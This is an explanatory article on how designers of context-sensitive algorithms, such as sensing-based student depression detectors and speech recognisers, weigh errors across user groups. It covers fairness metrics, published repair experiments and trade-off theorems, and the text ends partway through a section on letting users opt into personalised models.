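# Which users should a context-sensitive algorithm put first, and how can designers decide?

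## What is a context-sensitive algorithm, and what does it mean to prioritise a group of users?

A context-sensitive algorithm is a computer procedure meant to account for the different backgrounds, needs and circumstances of the people who use it. Designers of phone apps, wristbands and other adaptive systems try to build such algorithms, but a change that makes a system more accurate for some people may make it less accurate for others. Someone then has to decide whose errors matter most. Zhang, Das Swain and colleagues (2024) met this problem while correcting a sensing algorithm, and in *Illuminating the Unseen* they urged builders to ask explicitly "which group of users should be prioritized and to what extent?"

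Their case study was software that screens university students for depression. A phone records where students go, how often they unlock the screen and how many calls they make, while a wristband records sleep and steps. A program condenses these readings into measures such as hours spent at home or how much bedtime shifts from night to night. A statistical model then uses those measures to classify each student as probably having depressive symptoms or probably not. To train the model, researchers need students whose condition they already know, so they ask participants to fill in a standard depression questionnaire and treat the score as the truth.

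Much of this work uses GLOBEM, a dataset that researchers collected from University of Washington undergraduates in four yearly rounds between 2018 and 2021. *An AI Co-Data-Scientist for Prioritizing Candidate Biomarkers from Wearable Sensor Data* (2026) uses 704 person-terms of GLOBEM data from 497 students, and lists reduced movement and highly variable sleep among the signs of depression that recur from year to year. Other signs, such as phone use, are less dependable. *OAK-Mind* (2026) cites one study in which the link between phone use and anxiety depended on where people used the phone and changed between study years. It cites another that found generally small and statistically insignificant links between a person's phone use and later depression.

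### From context-aware to context-sensitive

Researchers usually trace the idea that software should respond to its user's circumstances to the Active Badge, a 1992 project at Olivetti. They usually credit the term "context-aware" to Schilit and Theimer, who in 1994 described software that adapts to its location and to the people and objects nearby. In *Towards a Better Understanding of Context and Context-Awareness*, Abowd, Dey and colleagues (1999) defined context more broadly as any information that helps to characterise the situation of a person, place or object. Under their definition, context-aware computing uses that information to give people what their task requires.

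In a longer paper of the same title, Dey and Abowd apply the definition to someone adding up a list of weights in a spreadsheet. The user's location is context, because a user in the United States needs the total in pounds and ounces and a user in Canada needs kilograms, but the presence of other people in the room is not, because it doesn't affect the sum. Their other example is a handheld tour guide that displays information about a site when a visitor walks up to it. The designer has assumed that people approach a site because it interests them, and has programmed the device to act on that assumption rather than work out why each visitor walked over. Dey and Abowd thought this division of labour was sensible because users would find it tedious to describe their situation, most would not know which details mattered, and the designer should have spent far more time thinking about it.

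Nigel Davies, whose project had built a real tour guide for the city of Lancaster, was a panellist with Abowd and colleagues. He used "context-sensitive" to describe systems that respond to changes in their environment. Zhang and colleagues, who again included Dey, gave the word a wider meaning 25 years later. They call a technology context-sensitive when it accounts for "diverse user backgrounds, needs, and situations of use" and so provides value to users. The older definition concerns what information a program uses. A tour guide that tracks location perfectly would meet that definition even if a visitor with poor eyesight could not read the screen, but it would not meet the wider one.

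Zhang and colleagues are also warier of the designer's judgment. They trace many failures to builders who rely on their own assumptions about users and on whatever is easy to sense. For *Towards Human-Centered Behavioral Sensing for Student Support*, Zhang (2025) interviewed 14 researchers in the field. One recalled a study that tried to infer the stress of Korean office workers from their keyboard movements. It failed because the workers typed gently even when angry, which the researcher attributed to cultural norms. Another suspected that people with regular routines are easier to analyse, so a system may offer more insight into their lives than into anyone else's.

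The wider definition requires value to users but gives no rule for dividing that value when a gain for some is a loss for others.

### Measuring who gets what

A *user group* is a set of users who share a trait or situation that affects how well the system works for them. For example, Android owners are a user group if developers trained the model mostly on iPhone data. Age can also define a group. Adler, Stamatis and colleagues (2024) point out in *Measuring algorithmic bias to analyze the reliability of AI tools* that younger people use their phones more than older people, so a model that treats heavy use as a sign of depression may rank a healthy young person as a higher risk than an older person with depression. They suspected that such mismatches explain why these tools do poorly in large, mixed populations. Their best model, built on data from 650 American adults, ranked a person with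 depression above a healthier one about 55% of the time, when chance would give 50%.

A *sensitive attribute* is a trait, such as gender, race or disability, that people use to check whether a system treats groups unequally. Owning an Android phone is not usually considered one, but it can be a proxy for one, such as income. Zhang and colleagues note that iPhones reportedly cost more than twice as much, so a system that fails on Android phones may fail poorer users in particular.

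Zhang and colleagues use 20 made-up people, six of whom share a sensitive attribute, to show how they compare groups. The counts below come from their example, and the percentages are calculated from those counts.

| | Six people with the attribute | Fourteen people without it |
|---|---|---|
| Depressed | 4 | 5 |
| Depressed, but the system misses them | 3 | 1 |
| Not depressed | 2 | 9 |
| Not depressed, but the system flags them | 1 | 2 |
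| False negative rate | 75% | 20% |
| False positive rate | 50% | 22% |
| Wrong predictions of either kind | 67% | 21% |

The *false negative rate* is the share of people with the condition whom the system misses, here three of the four depressed people in the smaller group. The *false positive rate* is the share of people without the condition whom it wrongly flags, here one of two. A *disparity* is the difference between two groups in a measure like these. The disparity is 55 percentage points for the false negative rate and about 28 for the false positive rate. With groups this small, one more correct prediction could lower the false negative rate from 75% to 50%, which is why Zhang and colleagues test every gap statistically before they call it a bias.

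*Balanced accuracy* guards against a different mistake by averaging the share of depressed people the system catches and the share of other people it correctly clears. If 10 students in 100 are depressed, an app that clears everyone is right 90% of the time but finds none of the depressed students. Its balanced accuracy is (0% + 100%) / 2, or 50%. For the 20 people in the table, balanced accuracy is about 64%.

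None of these numbers shows how much an error hurts. A missed case may cost little to a student who already sees a therapist and a great deal to one whom nobody else is watching. The *stakes* of an error are what it costs the person who suffers it, and *welfare* is how well or badly someone's life goes as a result of the system, whatever its accuracy. *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning* (2025) treats accurate predictions as a scarce good and asks who should receive them. Ordinary training looks for the prediction rule *h* that maximises

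E[ 1{h(x) = y} ],

where *x* is what the system observes about a person, *y* is that person's true condition, and the bracketed term equals 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one. The average is then simply the expected share of correct predictions. The welfare version multiplies each correct prediction by *v*, its value to that person:

E[ v · 1{h(x) = y} ].

If a correct result is worth three times as much to one student as to another, it counts three times as much in the sum. But only the user knows *v*, and any user who wants accurate predictions has a reason to exaggerate it. *Welfare-Optimal Classification with Accuracy Auctions* (2026) proposes an auction before training, with payments designed to get users to bid honestly.

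A model is on the *trade-off frontier*, which economists call the Pareto frontier, if no other available model would help one group without making the other worse off. In *Algorithm Design*, Liang, Lu and Mu (2021) represent each algorithm by its error rate in each of two groups. In their opening example, a hospital's algorithm diagnoses 90% of Blue patients and 50% of Red patients correctly, so its errors are 10% and 50%. If a model with errors of 10% and 40% were also available, the hospital could help Red patients without harming Blue patients, so its current algorithm would not be on the frontier.

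### Three ways to put a group first

"Prioritising" a group can mean at least three different things in practice, and a team may do one of them without the others.

The mildest way to prioritise a group is to measure its errors separately. *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems* (Barocas, Guo and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a test set with 90 people from group A and 10 from group B. A system that is right about everyone in A and wrong about everyone in B scores 90%, which hides its complete failure on B. Choosing which groups to measure already favours some people's problems over others'. The paper cites the Gender Shades study of commercial software that classifies faces by gender, which found higher error rates for darker-skinned women than for women overall or darker-skinned people overall. Separate checks by gender and by skin tone would have understated the problem.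 Measuring errors doesn't change any predictions by itself, but the results can shame or persuade people into acting. Follow-up work found that the companies responsible for the software did address the gaps.

A team can also prioritise a group by putting more data collection and engineering effort into serving it. The researchers whom Zhang interviewed suggested auditing a dataset repeatedly for missing kinds of people, collecting more data from them, offering cheaper devices, and monitoring performance across groups after launch. Better data for Android owners need not make the app worse for iPhone owners, so this kind of priority may improve the whole set of models available to the team. But it takes money and time, and a team with the budget to recruit 50 more students must still decide which students to recruit.

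Finally, a team can give the group's errors more weight in training. Training searches for the model with the smallest total error, and ordinarily every error counts equally. With a *priority weight* of 2 on group B, one wrong prediction in B counts as much as two in A. Training may then produce a different model, even with the same data and budget. If the old model was already on the trade-off frontier, any improvement for B makes the results worse for A.

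### Three models to choose from

Suppose the screening app has 1,000 users, 800 in group A and 200 in group B, and its engineers have built three models. The figures are invented, and a missed case and a false alarm each count as one error.

| | Error rate in A | Error rate in B | Errors in A | Errors in B | Total errors | Gap between groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 10% | 30% | 80 | 60 | 140 | 20 points |
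| Model 2 | 14% | 20% | 112 | 40 | 152 | 6 points |
| Model 3 | 22% | 22% | 176 | 44 | 220 | none |

Model 1 makes the fewest mistakes overall, but a user in B is three times as likely as a user in A to get a wrong result. Model 3 treats the groups identically, but it gives wrong results to 64 more people in A and four more in B than Model 2 does. If these are the only models available, only Models 1 and 2 lie on the trade-off frontier.

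That does not quite rule out Model 3. Liang and colleagues define a broader "fairness-accuracy frontier", which excludes an option only if some alternative has both lower error for each group and a smaller gap between them. Model 2 has lower error than Model 3 for both groups but a larger gap, so Model 3 could still be on this frontier. They prove that options with higher error for both groups but a smaller gap belong on it only when the inputs are skewed, meaning that one group does no better than the other even under the model that suits it best. Skew can arise when a hospital keeps less accurate records for its poorer patients. Even then, only a designer who cares about the gap for its own sake would have a reason to choose Model 3.

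Moving from Model 1 to Model 2 means that 20 fewer people in B get a wrong result, but 32 more people in A do. A designer can't tell from these numbers alone which model is better, because that also depends on how much the errors harm the people affected, and on whether the aim should be to serve the greatest number, the worst served or everyone equally.

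## What happened when researchers corrected a sensing algorithm for one group?

An experiment on a student depression detector led Zhang and colleagues to the question of which users to put first. In 2020 data, the detector missed depression at significantly different rates in first-generation students, who are the first in their families to attend college, and in their classmates. The disparity disappeared when the researchers added each student's first-generation status as an input. But in 2021 data, the modified detector had disparities between men and other students that the original did not have.

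The experiment was part of a search for two kinds of harm. *Identity-based harm* arises when a system works less well for people with a particular sensitive attribute. *Situation-based harm* arises from the circumstances of use, such as the user's phone or the temperature of the room. The two can overlap, since which phone someone owns may depend on income. Few researchers had looked for either. Zhang and colleagues cite a review of sensing research from 2018 to 2022 in which only 5% of studies examined harm to users with sensitive attributes, and 90% of those considered only gender and age.

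### Eight detectors and five attributes

In their first study, the researchers ran eight published detectors on GLOBEM's four yearly datasets, each of which covers ten weeks of a spring term. A score of 13 or more on the end-of-term questionnaire counted as at least mild depression. They left out a ninth detector because its balanced accuracy came out about 11 percentage points below the published figures.

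They compared students by gender, race, immigration status, sexual orientation and first-generation status. For each attribute, they split the students into two groups, such as men and everyone else, or white students and everyone else. They dropped disability because too few students reported one. *Using Self-supervised Learning Can Improve Model Fairness* (2024) used the same data and kept disability, but describes the groups as highly imbalanced.

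For each attribute, the researchers measured disparities in accuracy, false negative rate and false positive rate. They chose not to require that a detector flag the same share of every group, because equal shares would not have reflected a real difference between groups. First-generation students, immigrants and students who were not men had reported more depression in 2018 and 2021.

The researchers scored each prediction 1 if it was right and 0 if it was wrong, then compared the two groups' scores with a Mann-Whitney U test to check whether a disparity could be due to chance. The test gives a p-value, the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if group membership had no effect on the scores.

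Testing five attributes gives chance five opportunities to produce a false finding. The researchers therefore applied the Benjamini-Hochberg correction, which sets a stricter standard for the smallest p-values. They ranked the five p-values from smallest to largest and compared each with its own threshold:

threshold = (rank / 5) × 0.05.

The smallest p-value had to be below 0.01, the second smallest below 0.02, and so on up to 0.05. A p-value of 0.03 would meet the usual threshold of 0.05, but it would fail here if it were the second smallest.

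All eight detectors had significant disparities for at least some attributes. The more accurate detectors tended to have fewer, but none was consistently fair. Disparities were less common in 2020, and the researchers suggest this was because the pandemic affected students so strongly that it overshadowed other differences between them. They also read the nine papers behind the detectors and found that none discussed possible harm to users or reported consulting them about their needs.

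### Repairing one detector

For the repair described in their main text, the researchers chose a detector called Xu_interpretable. It was one of the two most accurate, with a balanced accuracy between 67% and 83% depending on the year, and it had few disparities before the repair. Of the 60 tests, which covered three measures, five attributes and four years, only one was significant, the false-negative disparity for first-generation students in 2020.

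The original detector did not use sensitive attributes. The repaired version took first-generation status as an input, both during training and when classifying the test students. It could therefore learn to treat the same behaviour differently in the two groups, or to rate first-generation students as more likely to be depressed whatever their behaviour. The researchers did not weight either group's errors more heavily.

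They then repeated the 60 tests. The 2020 disparity was no longer significant, but two others now were. Both were between men and other students in 2021, one in accuracy and one in the false positive rate.

To copy this repair, a builder would have to know every user's first-generation status. *CurvFed* (2024), a paper on fairness in human sensing, notes that most datasets in the field lack labels for sensitive attributes. It also warns that reducing one bias may make another worse.

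The researchers tried the same kind of repair on all eight detectors, adding each of the five attributes in turn. The table below shows what changed when they added first-generation status to two of the detectors. The Saeb detector is named after the first author of the study it comes from. Each number is the change in how many of the four years had a significant disparity, so −1 means one fewer year.

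| Detector and measure | First-generation status | Gender | Immigration status | Race | Sexual orientation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu_interpretable, accuracy | 0 | +1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Xu_interpretable, false negatives | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Xu_interpretable, false positives | 0 | +1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Saeb, accuracy | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Saeb, false negatives | +3 | +2 | 0 | +2 | −2 |
| Saeb, false positives | +4 | −1 | 0 | +1 | 0 |

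Correcting the Saeb detector made disparities in accuracy less common for every attribute. But first-generation students now had a significantly different false positive rate from their classmates in all four years, and a significantly different false negative rate in three more years than before. A plausible explanation is that the detector learned little from behaviour and relied on the new input instead. If it flagged more first-generation students because they were more often depressed, it would catch more of those with depression in that group but also wrongly flag more of those without it.

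### Which group, and to what extent?

Zhang and colleagues said builders should thoroughly understand users' backgrounds and specific needs to decide which group comes first. They also recommended involving users throughout the design process, without demanding too much of their time, to decide how much priority that group should get.

The researchers tested neither part of this answer. Both studies reanalysed data from other projects, and the researchers did not ask any students how they would weigh one group's errors against another's.

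Their example also shows a difficulty with the first part. To decide which attributes to examine, they drew on research that found higher rates of depression among women, first-generation students, immigrants, people who are not heterosexual, racial minorities and disabled people. This research helps a builder choose what to measure, but it doesn't help them choose between a disparity by first-generation status and one by gender, because both women and first-generation students are on the list.

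### How strong is the evidence for a trade-off?

The published results don't include the sizes of the disparities. The tables have columns of "adjusted p-values", but almost all the numbers in them are the thresholds from the formula above (0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 or 0.05). A value of 0.01 means only that an attribute had the smallest p-value of the five, and a separate mark shows whether it passed the test. A reader can't tell whether the original detector missed depressed first-generation students more often than their depressed classmates, or by how much.

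The same gap in reporting makes it hard to tell who, if anyone, was worse off after the correction. A disparity in false positives could appear because one gender received more false alarms, or because both received fewer but the drop was larger for one. In the second case nobody would be worse off. The improvement and the new disparities also occurred in different years, so the tables do not show first-generation students gaining while anyone else in the same class lost.

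Chance could account for much of the change. The Benjamini-Hochberg correction allows for testing five attributes within each comparison, but not for making 12 comparisons per detector (three measures in each of four years). If a detector had no real disparities, each comparison could still have up to a 5% chance of a false finding, so the chance of at least one in 12 independent comparisons could be as high as 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%. Xu_interpretable had one significant disparity before the repair and two afterwards.

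The improvement may have had little to do with knowing who was a first-generation student. When the researchers gave Xu_interpretable each student's race, immigration status or sexual orientation instead, the false-negative disparity for first-generation students also disappeared, and gender disparities in accuracy and false positives also appeared. Retraining the detector with any additional input may have changed enough predictions to move a few p-values across their thresholds.

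The results were even less encouraging across all 40 repairs, in which the researchers added each of five attributes to each of eight detectors. In 20 repairs, a false-negative disparity for the added attribute was significant in more years than before. In 19, the number of years stayed the same. It fell only in the repair that the main text describes.

However, some corrections did no visible harm. Xu_personalized, the other relatively accurate detector, makes predictions for a student based partly on students with similar patterns. Adding first-generation status, gender or immigration status to it removed a racial disparity in one year's false positives and produced no new disparities.

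According to the main text, the repair of Xu_interpretable also seemed to make it less fair by sexual orientation. But the tables mark no significant disparity by sexual orientation before or after the repair, and the appendix lists no change. Three numbers in the sexual orientation row (0.035, 0.038 and 0.027) cannot come from the threshold formula for five untied attributes, and each is lower than the one threshold missing from its column. If they are p-values entered by mistake, they would count as significant and the main text would be right. Nothing else in the paper confirms this, so the gender disparities are the only documented downside of the repair.

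Most of the detectors were also too weak for a fairness test to mean much. Six of the eight had a balanced accuracy between 50% and 61% in every year, when guessing would give 50%. *PULSE* (2026) notes that an earlier evaluation of 18 algorithms on the GLOBEM datasets found many results near chance when researchers tested a model on a different dataset from the one used to train it. A detector that labeled every student as not depressed would have no disparity in false negatives or false positives, because it would miss every depressed student and flag nobody. It would still be less accurate for groups with more depression. A designer who checked only those disparities in errors could mistake this useless detector for a fair one.

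### Pupils who were too warm or too cold

In their second study, Zhang and colleagues examined a model that predicts how engaged school pupils are in class. The data came from 23 pupils aged 15 to 17 at a private school, who wore wristbands for four weeks and answered surveys up to three times a day. The model used the wristband readings and weather data to predict a score between 1 and 5 for each of emotional, cognitive and behavioural engagement. Emotional engagement covers pupils' feelings of belonging and their emotional reactions to school.

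Because the model predicts a score, the researchers used mean squared error, the average of the squared differences between actual and predicted scores. They found no evidence of bias by gender. But for emotional engagement, the error varied with how pupils felt about the temperature.

| Pupils' view of the temperature | Pupils | Survey responses | Mean squared error | Average of actual score minus prediction |
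|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comfortable | 22 | 163 | 0.631 | +0.158 |
| Wanted it cooler | 20 | 77 | 0.822 | −0.140 |
| Wanted it warmer | 14 | 51 | 0.742 | −0.242 |

The square roots of these errors are about 0.79, 0.91 and 0.86, so predictions for uncomfortable pupils were typically worse by about a tenth of a point on a five-point scale. The researchers report a p-value of 0.011 alongside the lower error for comfortable pupils, but it comes from a test on the direction of the errors, shown in the last column. The model tended to predict too low when pupils were comfortable and too high when they wanted the room cooler. The researchers did not test whether the squared errors differed by more than chance.

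The pupil counts in the table add up to 56, although only 23 pupils took part, because most of them were in different temperature groups at different times. Giving priority to uncomfortable pupils would therefore mean improving the model for certain moments in almost everyone's day, which is much easier to defend than favouring one fixed set of people.

In 2024 the researchers suggested that the temperature result might indicate indirect harm to poorer people, who are less likely to have air conditioning. A study of one private school can't test that idea. In the first version of the paper, Zhang and colleagues acknowledged that the second study had not directly found harm to marginalised groups. In her 2025 dissertation, Zhang says the cause of the disparity is uncertain and lists chronic illness, the effects of medication and variable classrooms as possible factors.

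The researchers tried a repair here too. The model had underestimated emotional engagement by an average of 0.70 points for pupils in one language class, so the researchers added each pupil's language class to the inputs. The estimated difference between that class and the reference class fell from 0.72 to 0.24 and was no longer significant. The temperature difference hardly changed (0.286 to 0.288), but a difference between English lessons and chapel sessions grew from 0.49 to 0.58. No new disparities appeared. This is weak evidence about repairs in general, because that language class contained only two of the pupils.

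### Other studies of who gets accurate predictions

Small samples are common in this field. *Artificial intelligence in psychiatry*, a review, reports that the median sample in studies of passive phone sensing is about 60 people and that only 2% of studies validate their models externally. *Detecting momentary reward and affect with real-time passive digital sensor data* had a larger sample, 245 people with depression. Its models predicted answers to 12 of 15 questions about mood and motivation better than chance, but their performance varied with demographics and severity of depression.

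Attempts to repair depression detectors that use other kinds of data have also had mixed results. *Machine Learning Fairness for Depression Detection using EEG Data* (2025) tested several methods of reducing bias in models that classify recordings of brain activity. One method, loss reweighing, works much like a priority weight. It reduced one measure of bias in two models on one dataset, but in another comparison two fairness measures stayed poor whichever method the researchers used.

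The setting can change which method is fairer. In *Context Matters*, Bilalpur, Hinduja and colleagues (2026) compared a neural network with a simpler classifier that uses measurements of facial muscle movements. They scored racial fairness from 0 to 1, where 1 means that white and non-white people have the same rates of correct detections and false alarms. The network was fairer in videos of mothers talking with their children (0.73 versus 0.65), but the simpler classifier was fairer in interviews between patients and clinicians (0.87 versus 0.54). If this pattern holds, identity-based harm is hard to separate from situation-based harm, but the interviews included only seven non-white patients.

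The best evidence on why a detector fails some groups comes from a study of Android phone owners by Adler and colleagues. Their model used only behaviour, not age, income or other attributes. Among people with family incomes below $20,000, it ranked a depressed person above a healthier one 46% of the time, slightly worse than chance. The figure was 45% for people without health insurance.

The model also made systematic errors when comparing people from different groups. It ranked healthier unemployed people below depressed people from other groups only 38% of the time, so it tended to overestimate the risk of unemployed people. It ranked depressed people with jobs above healthier people from other groups only 43% of the time, so it tended to underestimate the risk of employed people. If a clinic used such scores to allocate care, it could send help to unemployed people who did not need it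 and miss employed people who did.

Adler and colleagues then found that some behaviours related to depression in opposite ways in different groups. More phone use in the morning was linked to a lower risk of depression at ages 18 to 25 and a higher risk at ages 65 to 74, although the older group had only 22 people. A regular daily pattern of movement was linked to a lower risk for people with family incomes between $60,000 and $99,999 and a higher risk for people below $20,000. The researchers suggest that poorer people may have more stressful reasons to travel, such as dealing with government offices to receive payments. During the pandemic, when much of the data was collected, regular movement could also mean having to go out to work and risk infection.

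A model that counts regular movement as a good sign for everyone will be wrong about people for whom it is a bad one. Zhang and colleagues tried the obvious remedy of adding each person's group to the model's inputs. Adler and colleagues thought this might help, but they cited earlier work in which demographic information did not necessarily improve predictions. They preferred separate models for narrower populations, which they said researchers would need to define by more than demographics.

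The researchers also tried fitting models to individuals using each person's earlier data. This raised the chance that a model would rank a depressed person above a healthier one from 55% to 68%. But assuming that each person's first questionnaire score would never change raised that chance to more than 80%.

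## Must better service for one group come at another's cost?

Improving service for one group worsens service for another only when the two compete for the same thing, such as a single model, a limited set of data or a fixed budget. Even then, the current model may be poor enough that engineers can improve it for everyone.

### What forces a trade-off

A trade-off can arise when the same signal means different things in different groups, as regular movement did for middle-income and poorer Android owners. Suppose an app can measure only movement and has 800 users in group A and 200 in group B, with half of each group depressed. The rule "irregular movement means depression" is right for 80% of users in A, while the opposite rule is right for 80% of users in B.

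If the app applies A's rule to everyone, it is wrong about 20% of A and 80% of B. If it applies B's rule, the figures swap. The designer could also choose between the rules at random for each user, but the two error rates would still add up to 100%. As long as the app can't tell the groups apart, lowering one group's error rate raises the other's by the same amount.

A model can also be too simple to serve both groups, even when its inputs include each person's group. A linear model gives each trait a fixed number of points and flags anyone whose total passes a threshold. If being older adds points, it adds them for men and women alike, so the model can't account for age raising the risk for men and lowering it for women.

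Then there is the cost of data. Suppose a team can afford to recruit 1,000 students and wants to estimate how common depression is in each group. If the true share is near 50%, the typical sampling error is

0.5 / √n,

where *n* is the number of students recruited from that group. With 800 students from A and 200 from B, the typical errors are 1.8 and 3.5 percentage points. With 500 from each, both are 2.2 points. A loses about half a point of precision and B gains 1.3, because extra data helps less the more of it a team already has. So the budget does force a trade-off here, but a lopsided one.

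### Fairness measures that conflict

A different conflict arises when the condition is more common in one group. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, examined COMPAS, a program that scores criminal defendants on their risk of reoffending. ProPublica journalists had found that among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been rated high-risk. The program's developer replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups. Chouldechova showed that when reoffending rates differ between groups, equally reliable ratings lead to unequal error rates. In these data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended.

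The proof is one equation. Let *p* be the share of a group that has the condition, and let PPV (positive predictive value) be the share of flagged people who really have it. FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates. Then

FPR = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × (1 − FNR).

If two groups have the same PPV but a different *p*, they can't have both the same FPR and the same FNR. The invented figures below show this for a depression app.

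| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 800 | 200 |
| Depressed | 160 (20%) | 100 (50%) |
| Depressed and flagged | 128 | 80 |
| Not depressed but flagged | 32 | 20 |
| Share of flags that are correct (PPV) | 80% | 80% |
| False negative rate | 20% | 20% |
| False positive rate | 5% | 20% |

A flag is equally reliable in both groups, and the app misses the same share of depressed users in each. But a healthy user in B is four times as likely as one in A to get a false alarm. To cut B's false positive rate to 5% while keeping its flags 80% reliable, the app could flag only 25 people in B. Twenty of them would be depressed, and the app would miss the other 80 depressed users in the group.

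Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for programs that give each person a probability instead of a yes or no. Their first requirement is that scores be calibrated within each group, so that 30% of the people with a score of 0.3 have the condition being predicted. The other two are that the groups have the same average score among people who have the condition, and the same average score among people who don't. All three requirements can be met only if prediction is perfect or the condition is equally common in both groups.

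A short calculation shows why. Let *x* be the average score of people with the condition and *y* the average score of everyone else, with both the same in each group. Calibration makes a group's overall average score equal to *p*, so

p = p·x + (1 − p)·y, which rearranges to p·(1 − x) = (1 − p)·y.

Two groups with different values of *p* can both satisfy this only if *x* is 1 and *y* is 0, which means prediction is perfect. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that the conditions can all hold approximately only if the data come close to one of the two exceptions.

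These theorems describe conflicts between fairness measures, but people sometimes read them as describing conflicts between groups. Suppose a better model still caught 80 depressed users in B but raised only five false alarms there. Both groups would then have the same false positive and false negative rates, while 94% of flags would be correct in B and 80% in A. One fairness measure would be worse than before, but neither group would have more errors.

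### What the frontier looks like

Liang and colleagues' graph is more helpful for conflicts between the groups themselves. Each possible model is a point, with group A's error on the horizontal axis and group B's on the vertical axis. Models nearer the bottom left are more accurate, and those on the diagonal have the same error for both groups. The inputs, meaning the information about people available to the model, determine which points a designer can reach.

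The shape of the frontier depends on two of these points, the one where A's error is lowest (A's best point) and the one where B's error is lowest (B's best point). Inputs are *group-skewed* towards A if A has lower error than B at A's best point and no higher error than B at B's best point. Inputs are *group-balanced* if neither group has this advantage, which normally means that each group has lower error than the other at its own best point.

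The movement example is balanced. A's best point is (20%, 80%) and B's is (80%, 20%), and the frontier runs between them. With balanced inputs, the designer can only choose whose errors to reduce.

Liang and colleagues illustrate the skewed case with a single test score that predicts correctly for three-quarters of one group and two-thirds of the other. The same rule is best for both groups, with errors of 25% and 33%, so their interests in accuracy don't conflict. But in this example, the designer can equalize the errors only by using a rule that is wrong about half of each group, no better than a coin toss. In other skewed cases, the groups' interests conflict along one stretch of the frontier, while along another both groups lose accuracy as the gap between their error rates narrows.

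If the model knows each person's group, however, the designer can set each group's error separately. In the movement example, the app would apply A's rule to A and B's rule to B, and both error rates would be 20%. Total errors would fall to 200, from 320 under A's rule alone. In the test-score example, the designer could equalise errors at 33% by making only the first group's predictions worse. The second group would gain nothing, since it already had its lowest possible error.

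Liang and colleagues also consider a policymaker who controls the inputs while someone else, such as a hospital, trains the model for accuracy alone. If the permitted inputs are balanced, withholding group identity leaves every policymaker in their framework worse off, however much they value fairness. If the inputs are skewed, some policymakers may do better by withholding it. The researchers checked two healthcare datasets and found skewed inputs in one. In the other, each group's best point lay on the diagonal, so fairness and accuracy did not conflict.

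The theory assumes that the designer knows the true pattern in each group and can use any rule, so it leaves out two of the causes above, scarce data and models that are too simple. In practice, engineers have to estimate the patterns, which may be why new gender disparities appeared after a depression detector was given data on who was a first-generation student.

### Better inputs and more data

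A new input can remove a trade-off between groups without revealing which group a user belongs to. For example, if regular movement is a bad sign mainly when stressful errands cause it, an app that could recognise those errands might not need to know anyone's income. Liang and colleagues point out that new inputs may also turn a skewed set of inputs into a balanced one. Designers would then have no reason to consider harming both groups for the sake of equality.

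The best evidence that more data can help one group with almost no harm to another comes from speech recognition. Conditions such as Parkinson's disease, cerebral palsy and ALS (a disease of the nerve cells that control muscles) can cause disordered speech, which can be hard for software to recognize. In *Towards a Single ASR Model That Generalizes to Disordered Speech*, Tobin, Tomanek and Venugopalan (2024) started with a large Google model whose training data had not represented such speech. They added about 1,000 hours of disordered speech, from 1,246 speakers, to roughly 100,000 hours of other recordings. They also varied how often training drew on the new recordings.

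The table shows word error rates, the number of mistakes per 100 words. The first three columns of results are for people with mild, moderate and severe speech disorders, and the last two are for typical speech.

| Weight on disordered speech | Mild | Moderate | Severe | US English | Clean audiobook recordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.7 | 29.5 | 48.1 | 13.5 | 2.4 |
| 0.01 | 8.2 | 21.9 | 35.2 | 13.5 | 2.4 |
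| 0.1 | 7.3 | 19.6 | 31.3 | 13.5 | 2.4 |
| 1 | 10.3 | 23.1 | 33.8 | 13.5 | 2.4 |
| 10 | 15.1 | 29.8 | 42.6 | 13.6 | 2.6 |

At a weight of 0.1, errors fell by about a third for people with speech disorders and did not change on either test of typical speech. The original model could therefore be improved for one group without making it worse for the other. Errors also fell by 26% in a test of spontaneous conversation, although it had only 29 participants.

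At a weight of 10, the model began to lose accuracy for typical speakers, but it lost more for people with mild disorders. They had more errors than before the researchers added any disordered speech, while people with severe disorders still had fewer. Too much emphasis on a group's data hurt some of its own members, possibly because the added recordings were of people repeating set phrases and the model adapted too closely to them.

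*Speech Recognition With LLMs Adapted to Disordered Speech Using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports a similar result for a language model trained to transcribe speech. Training on typical speech alone gave a word error rate of 70.9% on disordered speech. When disordered speech made up 30% of the training data, this fell to 50.4%, which is still about one mistake for every two words. Results for typical speech got only slightly worse. The word error rate rose from 17.1% to 17.2%, and a score for how well the transcripts kept the speaker's meaning fell from 86.6 to 85.6.

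### Separate models

In the first section's example, the choice was between Model 1 (errors of 10% in A and 30% in B) and Model 2 (14% and 20%). A team that can tell the groups apart could use Model 1 for A and Model 2 for B. Each group would then have the lower of its two error rates, with 80 errors in A and 40 in B. The total of 120 is fewer than either model would make alone. The team would still have to choose one model for everyone if the app can't identify which group each user belongs to, or can't legally use that information.

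Separate models need enough data for each group. In the language-model study, a model trained only on disordered speech generalised extremely poorly, so those speakers benefited from sharing a model with everyone else. As a compromise, Tobin and colleagues discuss starting with a shared model and then adjusting it to each speaker. On one set of test phrases, adjusting an older, smaller model this way cut its word error rate from 38.2 to 11.3. The large shared model's rate on the same phrases was 17.5, even after training on disordered speech.

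Personal models shift some of the burden onto the people they are meant to help. Each speaker has to record training phrases, which can be difficult for someone whose condition affects reading, movement, thinking or stamina. The model may also become less accurate over time, so the speaker may have to record more phrases.

### Letting users opt in

A designer can let people choose a model instead of assigning one to them. *Participatory Personalization in Classification* (Joren, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with 101 imaginary people. The only information available for predicting whether each person has a condition is their age and sex. A generic model ignores both, so its best guess is that everyone is healthy, since 51 of the 101 are. A personalised linear model uses both traits.

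| Group | People | Truth | Errors, generic model | Errors, personalised model | Errors when people may opt out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older women | 24 | All healthy | 0 | 24 | 0 |
| Younger women | 25 | All have the condition | 25 | 0 | 0 |
| Older men | 25 | All have the condition | 25 | 0 | 0 |
| Younger men | 27 | All healthy | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 101 | | 50 | 24 | 0 |

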